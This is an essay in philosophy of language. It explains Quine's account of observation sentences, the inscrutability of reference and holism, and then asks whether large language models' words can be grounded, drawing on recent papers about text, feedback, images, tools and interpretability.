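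In 1981 Quine tried defining observation sentences for one speaker at a time. A sentence was observational for a speaker if she would always give it the same verdict when the same receptors fired, and observational for a community if it was observational for every member. The Stockholm philosopher Lars Bergström pointed out in 1988 that this does not guarantee agreement. "I just felt a nibble" could pass the test for every angler on the bank, but when only one of them feels a nibble, the others will not assent to the sentence.

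In 1986 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed instead to locate the stimulus at the nearest cause that both speakers share, such as the rabbit itself. He called this a distal theory of meaning, and called Quine's a proximal theory because it stops at the body's surface. Quine declined, saying that he wanted to study how evidence gets from the senses to science, and that "shared situation" was too vague a notion. Bergström, in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, adds that mistakes are a problem for Davidson's theory. Someone might look out of the window and say "It's raining" when a neighbour is watering the lawn. The sentence still means that it is raining, even though the neighbour's hose caused the person to say it. Davidson could answer that meaning depends on what *usually* causes people to accept the sentence, but he would then have to say which causes are of the same kind.

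By 1990 Quine had stopped requiring that speakers share stimulations. In his new account, a linguist notices someone saying "Gavagai" where the linguist, in that person's place, would have said "Rabbit". The linguist then tries the word on similar occasions and watches for approval. A sentence is observational for a group if it is observational for each member and they would all agree on it when they witness the occasion. We judge who counts as a witness by imagining ourselves in the other person's position.

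This describes agreement between speakers without explaining it, and Quine's explanation in the 1990s relied on perceptual similarity. Two moments may affect a driver's eyes in almost the same way but be very different for the driver because the traffic light is red at one and green at the other. According to Quine, we can test an individual's standards of similarity by reward and punishment. We reward an animal for some response to one stimulus and penalize the same response to a second. Then we present a third stimulus somewhere between the two. If the animal responds again despite the penalty, the third stimulus is more similar to the first than to the second by that animal's standards.

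Each person has standards for which occasions seem alike. Two people's standards match if occasions that seem alike to one usually seem alike to the other, and we can say this without comparing their nerves. Quine called this match a "pre-established harmony" and explained it by natural selection. Our ancestors survived partly because they grouped things in ways that helped them predict what would happen next, and we have inherited their standards, which experience and society then modify.

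In *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, Vilardo (2022) argues that the dispute with Davidson was one of the main reasons for these changes. The dates partly support this, since Quine gave up shared stimulation only after the discussions of the 1980s. But he had seen the problem by 1965, and he never accepted Davidson's solution.

### Gavagai

People can agree completely about when to accept an observation sentence without settling what its words refer to. Suppose a rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai". After some checking, a linguist can confidently translate the whole sentence as "There's a rabbit". But the word "gavagai" might refer to rabbits, rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still attached to its rabbit. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing does not help, because anyone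 who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a stage and a part of one.

The linguist could point first at the ear and then at the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer should be yes if "gavagai" means "rabbit" and no if it means "undetached rabbit part". But to ask the question, the linguist must first work out which expression in the language means "is the same as". If the speakers say yes, a rival linguist can claim that the expression really means "belongs to the same animal as", and that the speakers have just agreed that the ear and the tail are parts of one animal. Quine thought that pronouns, plurals and the rest of the grammar we use to talk about objects are open to reinterpretation in the same way.

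The example depends on rabbits, their stages and their parts always turning up together. Quine later gave a more general argument using proxy functions, which replace each object with another, its proxy, so that no two objects have the same proxy. We then reinterpret every predicate (an expression such as "is tall", which is true of some things and not others) so that it is true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of.

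The course handout *Ontological relativity II* (2019) uses the sentence "Harry is tall" and replaces each object with everything in the universe except that object. Suppose Harry is 190 cm tall, Ann is 180 cm and Bob is 160 cm, and we count Harry and Ann as tall.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Harry" | Harry | everything except Harry |
| "Bob" | Bob | everything except Bob |
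| "is tall" | true of Harry and Ann | true of everything except Harry, and of everything except Ann |
| "is taller than" | true of A and B, in that order, if A has the greater height | true of everything except A and everything except B, in that order, if A has the greater height |

Now we can check some sentences:

- "Harry is tall" was true. "Harry" now refers to everything except Harry, which is one of the two things that "is tall" is now true of, so the sentence is still true.
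- "Bob is tall" was false. Everything except Bob is not one of those two things, so it is still false.
- "Harry is taller than Bob" was true and still is, because Harry has the greater height.
- "Someone is taller than Ann" was true because of Harry. It is still true, because of everything except Harry.

Under the new interpretation, whether "is tall" is true of something no longer depends on that thing's height, so the interpretation does not imply that most of the universe is 190 cm tall.

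Every sentence keeps its truth value under this method. If f is the proxy function, a predicate F was true of an object a exactly when the reinterpreted predicate is true of f(a). This holds because no two objects have the same proxy. If Harry is tall and Bob is not, replacing both with the moon would make "is tall" true of the moon because Harry is tall, and "Bob is tall" would become true. Longer sentences are built from simple ones with words such as "not", "and", "some" and "all". Their truth depends only on which predicates are true of which objects, so they keep their truth values too. "There's a rabbit" is still true in the same scenes, and the theory still implies the same observation categoricals.

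Quine concluded that no evidence could settle which objects our words stand for. He called this the inscrutability of reference, and thought it much less controversial than the indeterminacy of translation, because reinterpreting the words leaves the translation of each whole sentence unchanged. Asking speakers what they mean would not help, since we could reinterpret their answers in the same way. In our own language, Quine thought, we take our words at face value, so that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, "whatever *they* are".

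Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, objects that proxy functions do not preserve the relations to experience, as Quine claims they do. It does seem that a rabbit, and not the rest of the universe, reflects light into our eyes when we say "Rabbit". Quine can reply that "reflects light into our eyes" is another predicate, which we can reinterpret along with the others. This keeps the sentence about the light true, but it does not answer someone who thinks that the light itself, whatever we say about it, helps connect the word with the animal. Quine agreed that we could never have learned our language if we had started with objects as strange as the universe minus a rabbit. He thought this fact concerns how we acquired our theory and has no bearing on the evidence for it, but a critic who ties reference to learning will deny this.

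### Whether observation depends on theory

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued that what people observe depends on what they already know. Where a physicist sees an X-ray tube, a beginner sees a glass and metal instrument with wires and screws. Quine thought Hanson and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had wrongly concluded from such examples that observation cannot be an impartial source of evidence. He replied that "That's an X-ray tube" is an observation sentence for a community of physicists, because they all agree on it at a glance. If they stopped agreeing, they could fall back on sentences that every speaker of the language would accept. He allowed a few exceptions, such as the smell of a rare gas, which only people who know it can identify.

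Quine also held that an observation sentence is free of theory when taken as a whole, because people have learned to accept it in certain situations, but full of theory when taken word by word, because its words also occur in scientific sentences. Without these shared words, the observation would have no bearing on the science.

When the physicists fall back on common ground, the sentences they agree on are impartial but may not be enough to settle their dispute without auxiliary hypotheses. Two of them might agree that there is a glass object with wires on the bench, but they can't conclude anything about X-rays from this until they add assumptions about what the object is.

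Stored knowledge can also affect whether a person accepts even "There's a rabbit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who knows the rabbit on the lawn is a fake will reject the sentence, while another person who sees the same thing will accept it. The encyclopedia concludes that Quine never fully appreciated this, but that it only complicates his account. Learning when to accept "There's a rabbit" on sight is nearly all there is to mastering it, because things that look like rabbits nearly always are rabbits, and a child can learn the exceptions later.

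### Whether reductionism returns

In 1969 Quine wrote that an observation sentence has "an empirical content all its own", which sounds like the dogma he had rejected in 1951. A critic might ask why other sentences should not have their own evidence too. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Quine whether people could have a language in which every sentence can be tested against the evidence on its own. According to Verhaegh, Quine replied that observation sentences are already a rudimentary language of this kind, but that he saw no hope of a science without holism that was as powerful as ours.

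This answers the objection, because reductionism was a claim about every meaningful statement. Quine thinks something like the verification theory is right for a small class of sentences. He denies that we can extend it to the rest, because we cannot define them in terms of that class. The case of the fake rabbit also shows that even the sentences in that class depend partly on other beliefs.

### Causing a belief and justifying it

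Davidson's deeper objection was that Quine had kept a third dogma of empiricism, the idea that our knowledge consists of a conceptual scheme and some content, such as sensation, that the scheme organizes. Davidson accepted that the senses cause our beliefs. But he thought that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, so the firing of a nerve, which is an event, cannot be one. He also argued that placing anything between us and the world as evidence invites scepticism, because we can always ask whether the world might be quite different while the stimulations stayed the same.

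In a reply that Bergström quotes, Quine distinguished empiricism as a theory of *truth* from empiricism as a theory of *evidence*. The first holds that a sentence is true because it fits the whole of experience. Quine, like Davidson, rejected this. "It's raining" is true if it is raining, and the explanation should not mention nerve endings. But Quine thought that empiricism survives as a theory of evidence, which concerns what we are entitled to believe. Without it, he said, science would be "solely a quest for internal coherence".

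Quine replied to the sceptic that we have no standpoint outside science from which to judge it. If a theory agreed with every possible observation, he saw no clear sense in which the world could still differ from what the theory claims. This reply will satisfy only those who already agree that we cannot make sense of reality apart from our best theory of it.

That leaves the question of how an event in the nerves can justify a belief. Bergström suggests on Quine's behalf that, other things being equal, people are justified in accepting an observation sentence if they know how to use it and are receiving the kind of stimulation that goes with it. Suppose someone makes your nerve endings fire just as they would in the rain. You will wrongly believe that it is raining, but Bergström thinks you are justified. If someone instead produces the same belief by interfering directly with your brain,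 you are not justified, because the interference has bypassed your ability to use the sentence. If only beliefs could justify beliefs, this difference would be hard to explain, since you might have the same beliefs in both cases.

John McDowell took a third position in *Mind and World* (1994). He agreed with Davidson that a bare physical impact cannot be a reason for believing anything, but he thought that if only other beliefs can justify a belief, nothing in the world guides our thinking. He proposed that experience already involves concepts. We see *that* it is raining, and what we see can be our reason for believing it. He therefore thought that Quine could not consistently describe experience as a tribunal that judges our theories and treat it as mere stimulation.

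Quine could answer that, on his view, people reason from sentences they have learned to accept in certain situations, not from their nerve endings, which most of them know nothing about. These sentences are trustworthy because training has connected them reliably with rain, rabbits and so on. We know this only through science, which itself depends on observation sentences. Quine accepted this circularity because he was not trying to prove science from something more certain. His answer is probably enough for someone who wants to know how theories are tested. But McDowell asked how a belief can be about the world at all, and Quine's account of training does not obviously answer that.

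### What "grounded as a whole" means

On Quine's account, a language is grounded as a whole if its speakers have learned to accept or reject some sentences directly in the situations they witness, and if shared words and logic connect the other sentences to these. "The economy is in recession" need not match any scene. Someone may learn to accept it from a newspaper, and other sentences connect it with closed shops and people looking for work. These connections can be indirect and inexact, and the evidence need not determine which object each word refers to. But if a community had no sentences that its members accepted or rejected because of what was happening around them, none of its predictions could fail.

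## Whether a language model's words can be grounded as a whole

A language model that has processed only text seems to be in the position of such a community. It can produce endless sentences but has no scenes to check them against. Many models in 2026 also take images and act, for example by running programs, so the text-only model is now a limiting case. It is still the best place to start, because philosophers first argued about this kind of model.

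### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols could have a meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter. He had in mind older AI programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. His main illustration, as reported in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), is trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters that the learner cannot read. Someone who knows Chinese can interpret the characters, but then the meaning comes from that reader.

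Language models learn from text instead of following hand-written rules. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. During training, words that occur in similar contexts come to have similar vectors, so the vectors are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's grounding problem remains, because the vectors seem related only to one another.

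In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point with a story. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus has access only to the form of language, and that nobody can learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, from form alone. They expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a catapult out of coconuts.

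Language models now produce plausible answers to questions of that sort, so Coelho Mollo and Millière drop the prediction and suppose that the castaways might never notice the change. The remaining question is whether the octopus's messages would mean anything by themselves, even if they always made sense to the castaways.

### Five senses of grounding

People who ask whether a model's words are grounded may have different things in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

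| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a word or internal state with what it is about | "dog" with dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a word with stored perceptions and movements | "dog" with how dogs look and sound |
| Relational | a word with other words | "dog" with "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | two speakers' understanding of a conversation | both speakers make sure they mean the same dog |
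| Epistemic | a word with a store of information | "dog" with a database entry about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other four kinds connect one representation with another, which leaves open what makes the second one about anything. This counts against Harnad's own solution of connecting symbols with representations from the senses, since something must also make a stored image of a dog about dogs. They allow a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning.

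Quine's requirement does not quite match any of the five. He required only that speakers connect some whole sentences with the scenes they witness. He could not also require a separate link between each word and its object, because he thought reference was inscrutable.

### The holist reply

Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that the demand for referential grounding repeats the mistake Quine found in reductionism, because it treats each word as having its own meaning that we could compare with experience separately. Quine held that our statements face "the tribunal of sense experience" together, "as a corporate body". Havlík concludes that a model's words get their meaning from their relations to all the other expressions in its training text.

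Havlík also doubts that pointing can give a word its meaning. Someone who points and says "This is a cat" shows one animal at one moment, but "cat" applies to every cat, including those nobody has met. Havlík repeats the computer scientist William Rapaport's joke that we would have to supply a real cat with every dictionary. Even then, readers would connect the word only with their own idea of the cat. On Havlík's view, pointing helps speakers correlate their language with the world, but the meaning comes from the language. The unit of meaning is a corpus, a connected body of text. A corpus is big enough when adding more text does not change what its words mean.

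Quine would agree that words do not need separate links to things, and that pointing at a rabbit does not settle what "gavagai" refers to. But in his metaphor a body of statements faces the tribunal of experience, and Havlík keeps only the statements. A long fantasy novel might be big enough by Havlík's test, and its sentences might fit together perfectly, but no experience would count against them. Havlík describes pointing as a way to correlate language with the world, which is close to what Quine says observation sentences do, but Havlík thinks language can work without this correlation.

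Havlík's evidence is that language models use words appropriately although nobody has connected their words with things. This is good evidence that an individual speaker can do this without observing what the words describe, but weaker evidence that a language could work without any of its speakers observing such things, because the people who wrote the models' training text had seen many of the things they wrote about.

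### The missing edge

*Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate* (King, 2024) uses Quine to argue the other way. King accepts that a developed theory meets experience only at its periphery, but points out that children have to start at that periphery. Quine's infant learns "Mama", "red" and "water" as responses to scenes, before it can refer to objects. So even if a model's words refer, the model lacks something more basic, because it did not learn any words by responding to scenes it shared with other people.

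King aims to show that language models reveal little about how humans learn language, and does not conclude that their output is meaningless. King is also unsure what to make of the complaint that a model's words do not refer, since both Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky doubted that we can explain meaning by linking words to things. King's argument supports the conclusion that a model's words are not grounded even as a whole only if we also assume that a body of sentences needs its own contact with experience and cannot rely on other speakers' contact with it.

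King admits that Quine was probably wrong about infants. Experiments that the psychologist Susan Carey collected indicate that children distinguish kinds of object before they have the grammar to talk about them. King thinks this makes the difference between children and language models larger, because it shows how much a child brings to learning a first word.

By the standard of Quine's observation sentences, a language model has an edge, where its language meets experience, only if some of its sentences meet three conditions. Something other than a sentence must prompt the model's verdict on the sentence, other witnesses must agree with that verdict, and the sentence must share words with the rest of the language.

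For a language model, it also matters what an unexpected result changes. In training, an unexpected result changes the model's weights, the adjustable values that normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. An unexpected result that turns up while somebody is using the model usually changes only the context, which is the text, images and results the model is currently processing. This limits how much a single observation can change, but a model in use may still have an edge in contact with experience, just as a person with severe amnesia can still see that it is raining.

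### Reports by people who were there

Training text contains a huge number of sentences that people wrote because of what they saw. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text therefore carries information about the world, much as smoke carries information about fire. They add that people also learn about most things indirectly. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it.

Suppose the training text includes an old weather diary with the entry "Cairo, 3 March: snow". Given the words before "snow", the model assigns "sun" a probability of 0.9 and "snow" a probability of 0.001. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the word that comes next. It would have been about 0.1 for "sun" but is about 6.9 for "snow", so training changes the weights to make "snow" more probable there. But training would change them in exactly the same way if the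 diarist had been joking. The model was predicting what somebody wrote, and its prediction bears on the weather only if we assume that people usually write what they see.

The diarist's remark was an observation sentence for the diarist, but the model's prediction of it is not, because only text prompted it. A reader who was not there also has to work out from other sentences when and where the remark was made. Historians are in the same position with the weather in ancient Rome, and they can still test their theories against newly discovered documents. But they read those documents using knowledge they can check for themselves, such as that rain wets the ground. A text-only model has to get that knowledge from reports too.

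A language model stops receiving new reports when its training ends. If it snows in Cairo the next day, the snow doesn't affect the model until someone puts the news into its context or trains it again.

### Human feedback

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments. In the best-known method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers get high predicted ratings without departing too far from its earlier behaviour. When raters unexpectedly reject an answer during this training, the weights change, but a user's later correction, such as "No, that bridge closed last year", changes only the context.

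Training a language model on raters' approval is a little like Martha teaching Tom to say "It's raining", except that the model gets the encouragement without experiencing the rain. If a rater looks out of the window and approves the answer "It's raining in Leeds", the approval doesn't show whether the rater liked the answer because it was raining or for some other reason.

Feedback is also limited by what the raters believe. If most of them think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will favour answers that repeat the mistake. Raters give better feedback when they check an answer. Someone who follows a model's recipe and takes a raw cake out of the oven has made an observation, and their low rating can affect many of the model's later outputs about baking. Feedback therefore lets observations made by the raters, rather than by the model, count against the model's sentences.

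### Images and sound

A model that takes images can respond to something other than a sentence. Such models represent pictures and words as vectors in the same space, so a photograph of a rabbit on a lawn can prompt the output "There's a rabbit" without any text about rabbits. This seems to meet all of Quine's conditions, since people who look at the photograph will agree and "rabbit" occurs in many other sentences. A recording of rain could similarly prompt "It's raining".

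Davidson could object that a photograph of a rabbit is not a rabbit. Quine could hardly do so, since on his account a convincing fake prompts the same verdict as a real rabbit. The objection is also weaker when the picture comes from a live camera.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have another reason for doubt, which concerns CLIP, a 2021 system trained on batches of pictures and captions. CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. It is trained only to tell whether a caption goes with a picture, so they doubt that its internal states represent anything beyond that. They conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

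But Quine's child also begins by matching what people say with what is in view. The child and teacher, however, inherited matching standards of similarity, whereas a model's standards come from its training. Those standards will probably match ours for things people often photograph and describe, but may not for other things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track features of the world that correspond to no human concept. If so, people and models might agree about rabbits for years and then disagree about an unusual picture.

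How much an unexpected picture can change a language model depends on how developers built the system. In some systems, they kept a finished language model's weights fixed and trained only a link that converts images into vectors the model can use. Training on pictures of black swans could then change the link, but not the weights that make "All swans are white" a likely output. In Quine's terms, such a system meets experience at its edge, but training on pictures cannot revise its interior. If developers also adjust the language model's weights when they train on images, the pictures can change those weights too. In either case, a picture the model receives after training changes only the context, not the weights.

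### Tools and actions

A model that acts can also get results that nobody selected for it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the software that surrounds such a model a harness. The harness passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, adds the results to the context, and calls the model again until the task is complete.

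Suppose a model is correcting a program that adds up invoices, and the model writes that a certain test will print 120. The harness runs the test, and it prints 95. This refutes the observation categorical "Whenever this test runs, it prints 120." The fault might lie in the program, the test or the list of invoices, so the model faces the same problem as the mineralogist whose crystal did not smell.

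The number 95 is text, but it is the output that the prediction was about, not somebody's report of it. In this sense even a text-only model has a small edge where its sentences meet its input, since "This passage ends with a question mark" is also about something the model receives. But such a model can respond only to text. When a tool reads a thermometer and returns "4°C", the result is evidence about the weather only given assumptions about the thermometer, as Duhem said of readings in physics.

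In the invoice example, the unexpected result changes the model's context but not its weights. Van Duijn and colleagues write that learning during use plays a growing part alongside learning in training. They also describe how developers use records of models' actions as new training data. A failed test can then change the weights later, but only if someone includes it in that data.

Robot systems differ in the same way. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model split a spoken instruction into steps and a separate controller carried them out. The developers did not train the language model on the robot's successes and failures, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body added nothing to what the model's words meant. In their later post, they contrast SayCan with Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's models. Developers train these models on images, language,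 the positions of the robot's limbs and records of its movements, so training can preserve internal states because they help the robot succeed.

King's argument therefore does not apply, as it stands, to models that learn from images and actions. These models mostly learn from text before scenes, whereas children start with scenes. But in defending proxy functions, Quine separated how we acquired our theory from the evidence for it. By that standard, what matters is whether a result can now count against the model's sentences, and the test that printed 95 does count against them.

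It is less clear which sentences are tested together against the evidence. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content belongs to the model, to the whole system of model, memory and tools, or to a process that the system runs for a while. Suppose a harness saves a note that the invoice test failed and adds it to the model's context the next day. The note is then part of the body of sentences revised in light of the evidence, although the model's weights have not changed. A further question is whether such a system's outputs are coherent enough to count as a web of belief.

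### Reference inherited from other speakers

Some philosophers think that a text-only model's words can refer without any direct contact with experience. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could appear. In one, ants crawling over sand happen to trace its shape. In the other, a logic student called Luke sends it in a text message after reading it in a short article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved that result.

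Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel instead, so that belief cannot connect his word to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the connection by the history of the word. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. For similar reasons, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view, which is called externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind.

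A model's training text has the same history, so its use of "Peano" may also refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community. They take models' ordinary conversation as some evidence that it does, but do not claim to have settled the question.

This is a good reply to Harnad and to Bender and Koller, because it shows that a speaker can refer to something without having met it or knowing much about it. It helps less with Quine's question. Luke is ignorant about Peano, but he can check many other sentences by looking. A community of speakers who were all like text-only models could pass the word "Peano" along for ever, but nobody in it could find out that the sentence about him was false unless an earlier text settled the matter. An externalist can answer that each word has its reference separately, so it does not matter what else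 Luke can check. Externalists and Quine disagree here about what needs explaining.

The physicist Joo Yull Rhee thinks that externalism leaves out how a model uses the reference it inherits. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Rhee points out that we cannot look inside other people to check what they refer to, so we judge by what they do with a word, for instance whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and keep to the subject. Rhee calls this whole pattern of descriptions, inferences, memories and uses a referential profile. Humans build such profiles partly from perception, while a model gets its own from language, and training spreads them over many weights.

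This view is closer to Quine's than the externalist view is, because it makes a word's reference depend on a whole pattern of use rather than a single link. Rhee accepts that a model's grounding ultimately comes from what people do in the world. A profile can therefore explain why a model's outputs about Paris are coherent and mostly correct, but it will go out of date when the city changes unless images or tools contribute to it.

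### Grounding through training history

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words can inherit connections with the world, but they think something more is necessary. Smoke carries information about fire, as almost everything does about its causes, but it does not represent fire, and unlike a representation it cannot be wrong. They explain the difference by what a thing is for. Hearts are for pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive. Similarly, some nerve cells in the visual part of the brain are for detecting edges, because evolution selected them for that. When an illusion makes these cells fire where there is no edge, their signal is wrong.

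Training also selects among a model's internal states. If raters reward accurate answers, the states that help produce them survive because they carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states then have the function of representing the world, and that the outputs they cause are meaningful without an interpreter. They argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can be enough to give states this function in narrow domains such as board games.

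The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that models were already impressive before this extra training, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure gave meaning to words that had none before. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having meaning. Simple animals have internal states that represent the world, and a system could in principle produce impressive text without such states.

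More surprisingly, their view implies that two identical models could differ in whether their words mean anything. Suppose a computer fills a new model with random weights that happen to be identical to those of a trained model. The two models would respond to every input in the same way, but on this view the new model's words would mean nothing, because it has no history that makes some outputs correct and others mistaken. A follower of Quine need not accept this. If both models take images and one of them outputs "There's a rabbit" when the picture shows a teapot, everyone who looks at the picture can reject the sentence. Their agreement is enough of a standard, whatever the history of the weights.

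### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have none of the right kind. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean the cricket bat. What she said still seems false, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, and intentions determine which language's conventions a speaker is following.

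The intentions need not be conscious, as long as one of Sita's two concepts, the animal or the sports equipment, caused her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even unconscious intentions, because tokens often do not correspond to meaningful units, the token for "bat" has the same vector in both senses, and training teaches a model only to predict tokens. They also reject the reply that a model inherits its meanings. According to Kripke, someone who learns a name must intend to use it as others do, so a person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we pretend that a competent speaker produced the model's output and give it an "ersatz" meaning, from which we can still learn a great deal.

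The point about vectors is weaker than it looks, because the model adjusts each token's vector to fit the surrounding words. The token "bat" starts with the same vector every time, but the adjusted vector after a question about flying mammals will differ from the one in a cricket report, and the difference affects what the model produces next. Havlík explains that this adjustment is the main advance of current models over earlier ones, which gave each word a single fixed vector. The adjusted vector may not amount to an intention, but it resembles the internal state that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita, which fits one sense of the word and helps to cause the output.

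A follower of Quine would also question their first premise. If the evidence for what people mean is what they say and do in shared situations, Sita's intention is not a separate fact behind her words. Saying that she meant the animal is partly saying that she would take the sentence back once she saw the handle.

A strong argument against grounding in text-only models is a thought experiment about a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on the community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English speakers' texts, so what the writers meant would make no difference to it. But the argument fails for a model that also learns from images. If the community used "rabbit" for foxes, its pictures captioned "rabbit" would show foxes, and training would produce different weights. Training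 on images would miss only differences in meaning like Quine's proxy functions, which leave every sentence true in the same scenes, and those affect human speakers just as much. It is also doubtful that people who meant such different things would write the same texts, since what people write depends partly on what happens around them.

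## How much of the world relations among words can fix

The imaginary community that writes the same texts as English speakers may not be able to mean just anything by them. How far its meanings could differ depends on how much its texts fix about the world, and a model learns from text mainly how words relate to one another.

### Placing words by their neighbours

The simplest way to get such information is to count. Suppose that in a collection of text "tea" occurs near "drink" 8 times, near "cup" 6 times and near "shovel" never. For "coffee" the counts are 7, 7 and 0, and for "gravel" they are 0, 1 and 9. We can draw each word's three counts as an arrow in three-dimensional space. A common measure of similarity, the cosine, is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is 0.99 for "tea" and "coffee" and 0.07 for "tea" and "gravel", although the computer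 was given no definitions of the words.

Language models reach something similar without explicit counting. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, starts with Word2vec, a small network from 2013 that learns to guess a missing word from the words around it. It typically represents each word as a vector of about 300 numbers, and words with similar meanings end up close together. Some directions in the space also have a recognizable meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

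Current models start with this vector and update it at each layer. The model computes three shorter vectors from it, a query, a key and a value. It then compares the word's query with the keys of other words in the passage and adds a weighted sum of their values to the word's vector, with the most weight on words whose keys best match the query. In "Edith was given a toy lion", this can add information from "toy" to the vector for "lion".

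Grindrod and two colleagues had already argued that this is a form of meaning holism. No single number in a word's vector has an obvious meaning, and the word's position relative to other words is what matters, so relations among words seem to make each word mean what it does. Grindrod describes the picture of meaning that seems to be built into language models, but does not claim that their success shows the picture must be right. This caution is sensible, because we can often locate a thing by its relations without the thing consisting of them. For example, we can find a house from its distances to three churches, but the house would stay where it is if someone demolished the churches.

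Vectors give holists a definite measure of similarity, which Fodor and Lepore thought they lacked. Fodor and Lepore replied that this only moves the problem, because two words may be close in one space and far apart in another. Holists must still say which space is right, or how to compare positions in different spaces. Grindrod and his colleagues answer that we can compare a word's nearest neighbours in each space instead of its positions. The more of these neighbours two spaces share, the more they agree about the word. If the four words nearest to "cow" are "bull", "calf", "sheep" and "horse" in one space, and "bull", "calf", "goat" and "horse" in the other, the spaces largely agree about "cow", even if one has 300 dimensions and the other 3,000.

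This works well for two models trained on English, but it assumes that "bull" is the same word in both spaces. We match the words by spelling, which can mislead. English "gift" and German "Gift", which means poison, look alike but have quite different neighbours. Fodor and Lepore said holists may not assume such matches, so we would have to match the two networks of words by their overall pattern instead. This is sometimes possible. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite work from 2017 that aligned the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them, without a prior list of matching words.

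### Whether a meaning is a mixture of features

A word's vector could also get its meaning from the features that make it up, whatever vectors are near it. On this account, which Grindrod calls the feature composition view, "king" is a mixture of *royal*, *male*, *leader* and so on. This view revives Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor's attempt in the 1960s to analyse the meanings of words into basic parts, and it doesn't require holism.

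The evidence for it comes from attempts to look inside models. A layer of a language model contains many units called neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is a pattern spread over many of them. To find these patterns, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to copy the layer's activity. The activity passes through a middle layer of thousands or millions of units, and a training penalty keeps nearly all of them off at any one time. The units that stay on tend to respond to things people can recognize. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude. When they kept it strongly active, Claude identified itself as the bridge.

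Features like these might revive the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements if they made up the meanings of words. Grindrod notes that a defender of the distinction could now reply to Quine that whether there are analytic truths is an empirical question, as Chomsky had suggested before language models existed. If the vector for "bachelor" always contained an *unmarried* feature, researchers would have found an analytic truth.

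Grindrod doubts that the features can fill this role. Suppose we print each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. We could rebuild the words from the columns, and many columns would recur, but no column would be part of a word's meaning. So the fact that an autoencoder can rebuild a model's activity from features does not show that the features are parts of meanings.

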